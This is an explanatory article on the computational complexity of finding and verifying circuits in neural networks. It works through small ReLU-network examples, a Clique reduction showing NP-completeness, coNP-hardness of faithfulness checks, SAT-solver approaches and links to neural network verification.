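# The computational complexity of finding circuits and explanations in neural networks

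## What a circuit is, what is asked about it, and how difficulty is measured

An artificial neural network is a long arithmetic formula whose constants come from training. Anyone with access to the network can read these constants, but interpretability research is needed to work out how the network gets from an input to an output. One branch of this research looks for circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for some behaviour of the whole, such as how a language model picks the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers have built many automated searches for circuits, but different searches often return different circuits for the same behaviour, and some of those circuits fail to reproduce it.

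Better search methods may fix this, or the problem may require too much computation for any method to solve. Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory that any algorithm must use to solve them. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied it to a long list of questions about circuits and found many of them intractable. How much that matters for real models depends on the exact questions, because a small change in wording can make an intractable question tractable.

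### A network made of logic gates

The proofs concern the multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network in which neurons are arranged in layers and each layer feeds the next. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain multilayer perceptrons, so Adolfi and colleagues consider their results relevant to neuron-level circuit searches in transformers too.

The definition that most of this literature uses comes from Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. The input x is a list of zeros and ones, its features. Set h⁽⁰⁾ = x and compute one layer after another by

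h⁽ⁱ⁾ = f⁽ⁱ⁾(h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾),

where W⁽ⁱ⁾ is a matrix of weights, b⁽ⁱ⁾ a list of biases and f⁽ⁱ⁾ the activation function of the layer. In every layer but the last, f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: relu(z) = max(0, z). The last layer is a single neuron with a step function, which gives 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, so the network as a whole is a yes/no classifier. Classifiers in practice usually end in a smooth curve instead of a step, but their decision depends only on which side of a threshold the final sum falls, so the step loses nothing. The weights and biases are rational numbers. This gives the network a finite written description, and the length of that description is the yardstick for running times later on.

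A single ReLU neuron can act as a logic gate. If a and b are each 0 or 1, relu(a + b − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, so a neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes AND. A neuron with weight −1 and bias 1 computes NOT, as relu(1 − a). A neuron with weight 1 and bias 0 copies its input, which is useful when a later layer needs a value from an earlier one. Every Boolean function can be built from AND and NOT, so a multilayer perceptron can implement any logical formula with roughly one neuron per gate.

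Some formulas, such as "(a or b) and (not a or c)", need only one hidden layer. Each bracket is a clause, which fails only when every part of it is false. The neuron relu(1 − a − b) has value 1 exactly when the first clause fails, and relu(a − c) has value 1 exactly when the second fails. The output neuron has a weight of −1 on each of these neurons and no bias, so the output is 1 if neither clause fails and 0 if any does. The same construction works for any formula of this form, with one hidden neuron per clause. That neuron has weight −1 for every plain variable, +1 for every negated one, and a bias of 1 minus the number of negated variables.

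Hardness proofs use networks built by hand to encode a logical puzzle in their weights. Nobody trains a network to do this, but an algorithm that is supposed to work on all networks has to work on these too.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and the connections among them. In the perceptron the components are neurons, and in experiments on transformers they are often attention heads or the edges between components. For a network M and an input x, M(x) is the network's output, and C(x) is the output when the circuit C runs alone, with everything else removed. The circuit is faithful on x if C(x) = M(x), and a circuit that is faithful when it runs alone is called a sufficient circuit.

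A very small network can illustrate most of the distinctions that matter. The one used here has inputs a and b, hidden neurons p = relu(a + b − 1), q = relu(a) and r = relu(b), and output step(2p + q + r − 2). It computes AND redundantly, because p is an AND gate by itself, and q and r can reach the threshold together without p. On the input (1, 1), all three hidden neurons have activation 1 and the output is 1. The table lists every choice of hidden neurons to keep, with the inputs and the output neuron left in place.

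| Hidden neurons kept | Sum at the output neuron | Output | Faithful on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 0 | no |
| q | −1 | 0 | no |
| r | −1 | 0 | no |
| p | 0 | 1 | yes |
| q, r | 0 | 1 | yes |
| p, q | 1 | 1 | yes |
| p, r | 1 | 1 | yes |
| p, q, r | 2 | 1 | yes |

Five of the eight choices are sufficient. The minimum circuit, the one with the fewest neurons, is {p}. The circuit {q, r} is subset-minimal, meaning that none of its proper subsets is sufficient, but it is twice the size. A search that starts from the whole network and discards neurons one at a time will stop at {q, r} if it discards p first. The circuit {p, q} is only quasi-minimal. It has a known breaking point, p, whose removal destroys the behaviour, but q can be removed without destroying it.

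No single neuron in this network is indispensable, because removing any one of them leaves the output on (1, 1) unchanged. Adolfi and colleagues accordingly define a necessary circuit as a set of neurons that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit. In this network, {p, q} and {p, r} are necessary circuits, and no smaller set is.

The choice of test inputs matters just as much. The circuit that keeps only q outputs 0 on (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), as the full network does, but the two differ on (1, 1). An experimenter whose test set lacked that input would wrongly report the circuit as perfectly faithful.

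Here, removing a neuron means setting its activation to zero, which is called zero-ablation. A common criticism is that zero is an arbitrary choice and may be a value the neuron never takes in normal operation. Mean-ablation uses the neuron's average activation instead, which can change whether a circuit passes. Over the four inputs, p averages ¼ and q and r average ½. If we again keep only q on the input (1, 1), but hold p and r at their averages, the sum at the output is ½ + 1 + ½ − 2 = 0 and the output is 1, so {q} passes, although it failed under zero-ablation. Experimenters can also clamp neurons, fixing their activations at a chosen level to see whether the output changes.

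Patching replaces a neuron's activation with the one it has on a different input. On input (0, 0), every hidden activation in the small network is 0, and so is the output. Giving p the activation it has on (1, 1) changes the sum to 2 − 2 = 0 and flips the output to 1. Patching q and r together also flips the output, but patching q alone does not. Patching keeps the rest of the network running, so it locates the neurons that drive an output within the full network, whereas the test for a sufficient circuit runs the circuit's neurons on their own.

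### From a question to a computational problem

A question such as "Which neurons produce this output?" has a complexity only once it is stated as a computational problem, or query, with a specified input and required output. Adolfi and colleagues define each query by its coverage, size and property. Coverage is the set of inputs on which the circuit must behave as required. A local query covers one input or a finite list, and a global query covers every possible input. The circuit's size can have an upper bound, be left free or be minimised. The property is what the circuit must be or do, such as being sufficient, necessary or subset-minimal, or changing the output when ablated.

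In the local, bounded, sufficient version of the problem, the input is a network M, an input x for M and a number u. The output is a circuit C of at most u neurons with C(x) = M(x), or a report that no such circuit exists. The global version omits x from the input and requires C(x) = M(x) for all x. Some combinations are trivial. If the circuit can be any size, the whole network is a sufficient circuit, so that variant is interesting only when the circuit must also be minimal in some sense.

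Different properties suit different uses. A minimum sufficient circuit is the shortest available description of a behaviour, while a set of neurons that changes the output under patching is a candidate for steering the model. Someone who only wants to steer the model does not need to find the shortest description, and the two problems differ greatly in computational difficulty.

Complexity theorists prefer yes/no problems, so instead of "find the smallest circuit" they ask "is there a circuit of at most u neurons?" This change loses little. Barceló and colleagues point out for their own queries that if the yes/no version is hard, so is finding the optimum, since anyone who had the optimum could answer every yes/no question by comparing it with u. Conversely, binary search finds the size of the smallest circuit in a million-neuron network with about twenty yes/no answers.

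### Polynomial time, and why a large search space is not enough

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on inputs of length n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. The class P contains the yes/no problems that have such an algorithm, and theorists treat it as a rough stand-in for "feasible". One interpretability problem in P concerns gnostic neurons, which respond to one concept and not to others. Given a set X of inputs that show the concept, a set Y of inputs that do not, a threshold t and a number k, the problem is to decide whether at least k neurons have activation t or more on every input in X and below t on every input in Y. An algorithm can solve this by running the network once on each input, crossing off the neurons that fail, and checking whether at least k remain.

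The number of possible circuits does not by itself make circuit discovery difficult, though it is often given as the reason. A network of 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ subsets, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to try. But some problems can be solved without trying every candidate. Suppose someone wants to connect 50 towns with cable as cheaply as possible, given a price for each pair of towns. The cheapest network is a minimum spanning tree, and there are 50⁴⁸ possible trees, more than 10⁸¹. A simple procedure finds the best one by going through the pairs from cheapest to most expensive and laying each cable unless it would close a loop. It never has to undo a choice, because for any division of the towns into two groups, some cheapest tree includes a cheapest cable between the groups. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Khanna, Putterman and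 Song, with most of the ideas coming from an AI model, had found a deterministic algorithm for this problem whose running time is proportional to the size of the graph, which is the theoretical minimum.

As a primer, Lance Fortnow uses the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The search space is again enormous, but nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. The difference is that the cable problem has structure that an algorithm can use. It takes a proof to find out which of the two problems the circuit queries resemble.

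### NP, coNP and reductions

Such proofs classify problems by how their answers can be checked. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that can be verified in polynomial time. For example, the bounded local query for sufficient circuits asks whether M has a circuit of at most u neurons that is faithful on x. The certificate is the circuit itself, and it can be checked quickly by counting its neurons and comparing its output on x with M's, whether or not it can be found quickly.

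For problems in coNP, the "no" answers have certificates. A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values fix the output whatever values the other features take. Suppose a loan model rejects an applicant, and somebody proposes that income and postcode are a sufficient reason. If the model accepts another application with the same income and postcode, that one example refutes the proposal. No comparably short way to confirm the proposal is known, because confirmation has to cover every setting of the remaining features.

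Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient translation of instances of A into instances of B that keeps every answer the same. A fast algorithm for B would then yield a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. To prove a new problem hard, one therefore translates a known hard problem into it, not the reverse. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true.

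The clause-checking network can be used to prove that checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason is coNP-hard. Given any formula F made of clauses, we add a new variable z and a clause consisting of z alone, then build the network with one hidden neuron per clause. On the all-zeros input, the clause z fails, so the output is 0. The empty set of features is a sufficient reason for that output exactly when no input produces a 1. An input produces a 1 exactly when z is 1 and the other variables satisfy F, so the empty set is a sufficient reason if and only if F is unsatisfiable. Since writing down the network takes little longer than writing down F, a fast test for sufficient reasons would give a fast test for satisfiability, and therefore fast algorithms for everything in NP. Refutations are easy to verify, so the checking problem is also in coNP, and Barceló and colleagues classify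 it as coNP-complete for multilayer perceptrons. For a single perceptron with no hidden layer, the same check takes polynomial time.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that the bounded local query for sufficient circuits is NP-complete. Because the query is in NP, each instance translates efficiently into an instance of SAT. Interpretability researchers can therefore use existing SAT solvers, which have been developed over decades and handle many large instances well.

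### Above NP

That route is unavailable when the circuit has to be faithful on every input. The query is then whether there is a circuit C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x) for all x. A proposed circuit is no longer enough to prove that it is correct, because with n input features there are 2ⁿ inputs on which it might fail. Problems of the form "does some C exist such that for all x a checkable condition holds" make up the class Sigma-2, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Equivalently, these are the problems solvable in NP with an oracle that answers NP questions instantly. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the global query is complete for Sigma-2. Unless NP and Sigma-2 are the same class, which hardly anyone believes, the query cannot be efficiently translated into a single SAT instance.

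The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting the certificates of an NP problem, such as counting the sufficient circuits a network has for a given input. The small network above has five, and for networks in general the problem is #P-complete. The count matters in practice because a heuristic is more likely to find a good circuit when there are many. Counting certificates is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since one exists exactly when the count is above zero, and it can be much harder. For example, it is easy to tell whether a single perceptron with some features fixed can output 1, by switching on the free features with positive weights, switching off the rest, and checking the output. Barceló and colleagues report that counting the settings of the free features that yield a 1 is #P-complete even for a single perceptron.

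All these classifications concern the worst case, so a query is hard if no efficient algorithm solves every instance. They don't establish how hard the query is on networks produced by training. Adolfi and colleagues defend using worst-case analysis by arguing that too little is known about the structure of trained networks to justify a more favorable assumption, though they grant that helpful structure may exist. Theorists also study whether a problem becomes easy when a parameter such as depth stays small or when an approximate answer is enough.

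### What the hardness results take for granted

Proving that a circuit query is NP-hard rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. If P equaled NP, coNP and Sigma-2 would also equal P, and every local and global yes/no query described so far would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

As of December 2026, whether P = NP is still an open question. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. Fortnow agrees, but wrote on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December that no proof would come in Fortnow's lifetime "by man or machine". A week earlier, Aaronson (2026), who also expects P ≠ NP, predicted in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof "is not far". Aaronson was responding to a series of results from AI systems, including proofs by Anthropic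 and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as an easier problem to solve first.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture related to P ≠ NP, held that the worst-case time needed to solve SAT grows exponentially (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October 2026. This does not establish that P equals NP, because a running time such as 2^√n grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Aaronson lowered an estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% on the news, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. The disproof has a modest effect on circuit queries. NP-hardness still rules out polynomial-time algorithms if P ≠ NP, but authors can no longer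 use the hypothesis to infer that the running time must be exponential or close to it.

Resolving P versus NP would not settle what is practical either. Fortnow points out that an algorithm proving P = NP might be too slow ever to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still do well on the instances people care about.

### How the questions came to be asked

In 2019 Ramaswamy studied a few queries about circuits in biological nervous systems, modelling the brain as an abstract graph that was too general to yield conclusions about artificial networks. A year later Barceló and colleagues studied artificial networks, but asked about inputs instead of neurons. They wanted to test the folklore that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than deep networks, and proposed to call one class of models more interpretable than another if queries about it fall in a lower complexity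 class. Their results largely supported the folklore, although they did not present their definition as the right account of interpretability, which is partly subjective. Subercaseaux, a member of the group, named the complexity of circuit queries as an open problem the same year. Adolfi approached that problem from cognitive science, first in a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Bristol and then with Vilas and Wareham in a paper presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. The paper was the first systematic study of circuit queries. It covers sufficiency, ablation, clamping, patching, necessity and robustness, in local and global versions, and leaves several questions open, including whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a subset-minimal sufficient circuit when its size does not matter.

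## Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces one output

The bounded local query for sufficient circuits sets about the weakest requirement a circuit query can, because only the circuit's output on the input x matters. The query is still NP-complete, and the proof by Adolfi and colleagues has two parts.

Proving membership in NP is the easy half, because checking a proposed circuit takes one run of the circuit and one of the full network M. Each run takes one multiplication and one addition per connection, and the numbers gain only a modest number of digits per layer, so the check takes polynomial time.

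The other half of the proof is a reduction from Clique. A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by an edge, and a clique is a group of vertices in which every pair is joined. Clique is the problem of deciding whether a given graph has a clique of k vertices. Fortnow's example is a search for 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other. Richard Karp proved Clique NP-complete in 1972. The reduction must turn any graph and any k into a network, an input and a size limit, so that a faithful circuit within the limit exists exactly when the graph has a clique of size k.

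### A graph written as a network

Adolfi and colleagues build the network in four layers, and every connection has weight 1.

- The input layer is a single neuron, and the input is x = 1.
- The first hidden layer has one neuron per vertex, with bias 0. Each of them simply copies the input.
- The second hidden layer has one neuron per edge, with bias −1. It receives the neurons of the edge's two endpoints, so it is an AND gate: relu(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 if both endpoints are present, and 0 if either is missing.
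- The output neuron receives every edge neuron and has bias −(k(k−1)/2 − 1).

A clique of k vertices has k(k−1)/2 edges, one for each pair. The output bias therefore lets the sum rise above zero only when at least that many edge neurons are active.

The proof requires a step function that outputs 1 only for sums above zero. The step function described earlier, which Adolfi and colleagues include in their definitions, also outputs 1 at exactly zero. With that version, a circuit with one edge too few could pass, and the reduction would fail. Lowering the output bias by 1 would fix this. The rest of this section uses the version that outputs 1 only above zero.

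The size limit is u = k + k(k−1)/2 + 2, which is enough for k vertex neurons, the edge neurons of a clique, the input and the output. If the graph has a clique of size k, the circuit made of exactly these neurons fits the limit and outputs 1, because the sum at its output neuron is 1. The full network also outputs 1, since all its edge neurons are active, so the circuit is faithful.

Conversely, suppose that some circuit of at most u neurons is faithful. It must contain the input and output neurons, and it needs at least k(k−1)/2 active edge neurons to get the sum above zero. That leaves room for at most k vertex neurons. An edge neuron is active only if the circuit also contains both endpoints, and k vertices have only k(k−1)/2 pairs. So the circuit must have exactly k vertex neurons, and every pair of those vertices must have an edge, which means they form a clique.

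The published proof implicitly assumes that the graph has at least k(k−1)/2 edges. With fewer, the full network would output 0, and the output neuron alone would match it. To close this gap, the translation can count the edges first. If there are too few, the graph has no clique of size k, so the translation can produce a fixed network for which the answer is known to be no. One such network is the one for a square with k = 3, because a square has four edges and no triangle.

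### A graph with four vertices

In this example, k = 3 and the graph has vertices a, b, c and d and edges ab, bc, ca and cd. It is a triangle with an extra vertex, d, attached to c. Its network has 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 neurons, the output bias is −2, and the size limit is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. The table gives the results for several choices of neurons, all of which include the input and output neurons.

| Vertex neurons kept | Edge neurons kept | Total neurons | Sum at the output neuron | Output |
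|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | ab, bc, ca, cd | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| a, b, c | ab, bc, ca | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b, c, d | bc, ca, cd | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b, c | bc, ca, cd | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| a, b, c | ab, bc | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The triangle's circuit, in the second row, is the only faithful one with at most 8 neurons. Replacing ab with cd still gives three edges, but they touch four vertices, so the circuit needs d as a ninth neuron. Without d, the neuron for cd receives only 1 from c, so its activation is relu(1 − 1) = 0 and the sum falls to zero. The same happens with any other three edges that include cd. Only a triangle fits three edges on three vertices. Under the other convention for the step function, the circuit in the last row would pass with only seven neurons and two edges.

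Choosing which of the eight hidden neurons to keep gives 2⁸ = 256 possible circuits, of which seven are faithful: the triangle's circuit, five circuits of nine neurons, and the whole network. As in the earlier example, a search that discards one neuron at a time can miss the smallest faithful circuit. If it discards ab first, it arrives at the circuit in the third row of the table, where removing any further neuron changes the output.

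### Where the difficulty lies

Each neuron in this network has a plain meaning, such as "vertex b" or "edge bc", and every activation on the input is 1. An input of 0 gives an output of 0, so the network as a whole just copies its input. Finding the smallest circuit is still as hard as Clique, even for someone who knows what each neuron and the whole network do, so better descriptions of individual neurons would not help.

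The input cannot be the cause of the difficulty either, because it is a single bit. In the earlier proof about sufficient reasons, the difficulty came from the many settings of the free features, but here only the choice of neurons varies. The network also does not need large weights or many layers. It has two hidden layers however large the graph is, so the query remains hard at that fixed depth. Adolfi and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty to choosing a subset. They prove matching hardness results for the versions where the answer is the circuit itself or a minimum circuit, so the difficulty does not come from the yes/no wording.

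### Using a SAT solver

NP-completeness also has a practical benefit, the option of handing a circuit query to a SAT solver.

The translation is small enough to write out for the four-vertex network. Eight variables represent whether the circuit keeps each hidden neuron, and four more represent whether each edge is active. Twelve clauses allow an edge ab to be active only if the circuit keeps the neurons ab, a and b. At least three of the four edges must be active, so every pair of edges must include an active one, which takes 6 clauses. The circuit may keep at most six hidden neurons, so every set of seven must include a discarded one, which takes 8 clauses. The only assignment that satisfies all 26 clauses is the one for the triangle's circuit.

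In larger networks, listing all such combinations would take far too many clauses. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy of adding auxiliary variables that do the counting in binary. These enlarge the search space in theory but often speed up the solver. Weights other than 1 also require binary multiplication. Mixed-integer programming, which optimises over whole numbers and fractions together, handles such weights more directly. *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020) uses this method to represent a trained ReLU network, with one yes/no variable per neuron recording whether the neuron is active.

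If no circuit of at most u neurons exists, modern SAT solvers, unlike heuristic searches, can produce a proof of this that a separate program can check. Such proofs can be enormous. Fichte and colleagues mention one of about 200 terabytes for a problem about Pythagorean triples.

Solvers' performance on circuit queries is hard to predict from their performance on other problems. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how solving time grows on formulas from bounded model checking, which tests whether a design can go wrong within a given number of steps. As the number of steps increased from 1 to 100, solving time grew linearly in 333 of the 766 families of formulas, faster than linearly but still polynomially in 268, and exponentially in 148. The other 17 fitted none of these patterns. No obvious difference in form would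 let a user tell in advance which families would be easy.

Formulas chosen to challenge solvers are harder. *SAT-ACT* (2026) reports a test on 1,200 formulas from the SAT Competitions of 2023 to 2025, in which neither version of a leading solver could solve 411 of them within the limit of 5,000 seconds. Practical problems with millions of variables are often solvable, according to *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025), while the best solvers fail on certain random formulas that are much smaller. Solvers are still improving, partly through AI. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes an AI system that rewrote existing solvers. One of the rewritten solvers, AE_KISSAT, solved 327 formulas in the 2025 competition, compared with 321 for its rival kissat-public.

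*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) also applies a solver to circuits, but uses a different translation. The method looks for blocking sets, which share at least one member with every faithful circuit, as the necessary circuits defined earlier do. If adding neurons to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, the smallest set of neurons that includes a member of every blocking set is a minimum circuit.

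The four-vertex network meets this condition because all its weights are positive. The input neuron, the output neuron, a, b and c each form a blocking set alone. Any two edge neurons also form a blocking set, because removing both leaves at most two edges. So does d together with any one of ab, bc and ca. The smallest selection consists of the five neurons that each form a blocking set alone, plus ab, bc and ca, which is the triangle's circuit again.

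Finding the smallest selection is the minimum hitting set problem, which is also NP-complete, but solvers can often find it. Hadad and colleagues used a solver for MaxSAT, the variant of SAT where the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. They ran it on small image classifiers. The units were single neurons in a network for handwritten digits and convolutional filters in the others. They tried only blocking sets of up to three members, so the answer was in general a lower bound on the size of the minimum circuit. In some runs a greedy search found a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

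They required the circuit's output to stay close to the network's over a continuous region of inputs and of values for the removed units, which is stricter than requiring agreement on one input. The verification software that checks this does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. The query about a single input does not need this software, but size is still an obstacle. A direct translation of the network into a formula has to represent every weight that could matter, so a language model with billions of weights would yield a formula with billions of parts.

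### From the construction to real models

The smallest circuit is easy to find even in many of the networks hand-built for the proof. For example, if no vertex in the underlying graph has more than ten edges, an algorithm can quickly find the largest clique by trying all groups of neighbours around each vertex. Trained networks may also be easy, for different reasons.

The theorem also assumes that the units are neurons. Many circuit searches in transformers use larger units, such as the whole perceptron layers and parts of attention heads in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025). Researchers had also come to doubt that neurons were useful units, and turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Recent results make neurons look more promising, so the theorem covers a kind of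 search that people want to run. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits made of neurons perform as well as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features at the same sparsity. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites further examples, including small sets of neurons that carry out arithmetic by detecting properties such as whether a number falls in a certain range.

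Experimenters also usually accept a circuit whose performance is within some margin of the full model's. This makes no difference for the network in the proof, because its output is either 0 or 1 and any margin below 1 still requires exact agreement. But a language model produces graded scores, which experimenters average over many prompts, so a margin could allow much smaller circuits.

Zero-ablation matters more to the argument. Under mean-ablation over the inputs 0 and 1, every removed hidden neuron in the four-vertex network has activation ½. A circuit with only a, b and ab in the hidden layers then has a sum of 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ − 2 = ½ at the output, so it passes with five neurons in total and no triangle. The query may still be hard under mean-ablation, but proving that needs a different network. The choice of ablation also matters in trained networks. Hadad and colleagues tested circuits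 found with zero-ablation in the digit classifier by letting the removed neurons take any values they could reach on a region of inputs, and only 58% stayed within the tolerance.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that the result carries over to transformers, the subject of most current circuit research, because a search through a transformer's neurons includes a search through the perceptrons inside it. The argument can be made exact for a simplified transformer with ReLU neurons and no normalisation between layers. The construction sets the output of every attention head to zero, puts the vertex neurons in the first block's perceptron and the edge neurons in the second block's, and applies the threshold in the final readout. A smallest circuit then leaves out the attention heads, and finding it again means finding a clique. Normalisation and smooth activation functions would complicate the construction,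 and a search whose units are whole heads or layers would need a separate proof.

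## Checking whether a proposed circuit is faithful

Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output on one input is NP-hard, but testing a proposed circuit on that input takes only two runs, one of the circuit and one of the full network. Experimenters usually want agreement on more than one input. Testing a list of inputs takes two runs per input, and random sampling can bound how often the circuit and the network disagree across a population of inputs. Checking that they agree on every possible input is coNP-complete, and searching for a small circuit that passes this check is harder still.

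### Lists and samples

Checking a circuit on a list of m inputs takes 2m runs, one of the network and one of the circuit for each input. Storing the network's outputs reduces this to m runs for each additional circuit. The result is exact for the listed inputs but doesn't establish whether the circuit is faithful on others.

Sampling can put a statistical limit on how often a circuit disagrees with the network, whatever the size of the network or the number of possible inputs. Suppose the inputs come from some distribution, such as prompts generated from a template, and the circuit disagrees with the network on a fraction p of them. The probability that n independent samples contain no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is just under 5%. So if 3,000 samples show no disagreement, the rate of disagreement is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, if n samples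 show no disagreement, the limit at that confidence is about 3/n.

The result is looser when faithfulness is a score between 0 and 1, averaged over prompts. An experimenter can then use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With 3,000 sampled prompts, the two averages are within 0.025 of each other with 95% confidence.

Both figures apply only if the experimenter chose the circuit before drawing the samples. A search that tries many circuits on the same samples may return one that passed by luck. A larger sample can guard against this for every circuit the search could return. A network of 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ circuits, and each circuit with a disagreement rate above 0.1% has a chance of at most e^(−0.001n) of passing n samples. About 211,000 samples keep the sum of these chances below 5%. That is about seventy times as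 many as before, but still manageable, because the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of circuits. Testing the chosen circuit on fresh samples requires only 3,000 more.

The guarantee holds only for the distribution the samples came from, and the same limit applies to the statistical tests that researchers run on published circuits. A circuit that passes on prompts generated from a template may fail on prompts that users write.

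### Agreement on every input

To show that the check on all inputs is coNP-complete, we build a network for any formula F made of clauses. As in the earlier clause-checking network, the first hidden layer has one neuron per clause, whose activation is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The second hidden layer is a single neuron, h = relu(1 − the number of failed clauses), which is 1 if the input satisfies F and 0 otherwise. The output is step(h), where step again outputs 1 only for sums above zero.

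The proposed circuit keeps every neuron except h. Without h, no signal reaches the output neuron, so the circuit always outputs 0. The full network outputs 1 on exactly the inputs that satisfy F. The circuit is therefore faithful on every input if and only if F is unsatisfiable, so a fast check for faithfulness would give a fast test for satisfiability.

For example, with the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)", the network outputs 1 on four of the eight possible inputs, and the circuit is wrong on those four. Adding the clauses "not b" and "not c" makes the formula unsatisfiable. Since b must be false, a must be true to satisfy the first clause, and c must then be true to satisfy the second, which contradicts "not c". The network therefore always outputs 0, so the circuit is faithful.

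Checking faithfulness is in coNP because a single input on which the circuit and the network differ is enough to show that the circuit is unfaithful, and running both on that input confirms the difference. If every faithful circuit had a short proof of its faithfulness, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt.

The circuit in this construction lacks only one neuron, so it is coNP-complete even to decide whether removing a single given neuron leaves the output unchanged on every input. The difficulty comes entirely from the number of inputs, whereas in the search for a circuit that reproduces one output it came from the number of circuits.

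The construction also shows that random sampling can miss a circuit's errors. If F has 30 variables and only one satisfying assignment, the circuit is wrong on about one input in a billion, and a sample of 3,000 random inputs has about a three in a million chance of including that input. Someone who only cares about average behaviour can ignore an error this rare, but it matters when looking for a backdoor, which is a rare trigger planted in a model to change its behaviour.

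### The same problem in verification

Researchers in neural network verification have worked on this kind of check for years. A verifier receives a network, a region of inputs and a description of an unwanted output, and must decide whether any input in the region produces that output. A typical question is whether an image classifier ever changes its answer when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

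Hadad and colleagues express faithfulness in this format by joining a circuit and its network into one larger network with shared inputs, so that a verifier can compare the two outputs. The larger network has up to twice as many neurons as the original.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) credits the proof that verification is NP-hard to Katz et al. (2017) and Sälzer and Lange (2021). Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in the earlier proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer. This result applies to deciding whether a violation exists. Deciding whether the network is safe on the whole region reverses the yes and no answers, so that version is coNP-complete, like checking faithfulness.

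Verifiers usually work with real-valued inputs, so a hardness proof has to rule out inputs such as 0.4, which are not truth values. One way is to compute x − relu(2x − 1) for each input x between 0 and 1. This equals x up to ½ and 1 − x above ½, so it is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The proof can then treat any input that gives a nonzero result as invalid.

Real-valued inputs also make it less obvious that the problem is in NP, since a violating input might have infinitely many digits. The certificate can instead list which ReLU neurons are active. Once that list is fixed, every neuron computes a linear function of the input, so linear programming can check in polynomial time whether any violating input activates exactly those neurons.

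Practical verifiers compute bounds instead of going through all such lists. The small network from the start has hidden neurons p = relu(a + b − 1), q = relu(a) and r = relu(b), and output step(2p + q + r − 2). The circuit that keeps p and q agrees with the network on all four inputs made of zeros and ones. If a and b are each between 0.9 and 1, then p is between 0.8 and 1, the network's sum 2p + q + r − 2 is between 1.4 and 2, and the circuit's sum 2p + q − 2 is between 0.5 and 1. Both sums are positive, so this one calculation proves that the circuit and the network agree on all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

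For a and b from 0.5 to 1, the same calculation puts the network's sum between −1 and 2 and the circuit's between −1.5 and 1. These bounds don't show whether the outputs always agree, so a verifier splits the region into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each. Here it would find that the outputs differ at a = b = 0.75, where the network's sum is 0.5 and the circuit's is −0.25. The best verifiers use tighter bounds, and often split on whether a neuron is active instead of on the inputs. In the worst case, though, the number of pieces doubles with every neuron they split on.

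Transformers can be harder to check. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange asked whether any input makes a given transformer encoder accept. With inputs of unlimited length and exact arithmetic, no algorithm can answer this for every encoder. With fixed-width arithmetic, which real computers use, algorithms exist, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard in some settings. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Theorists have proved that NEXPTIME contains problems outside P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem in those settings, even if P = NP.

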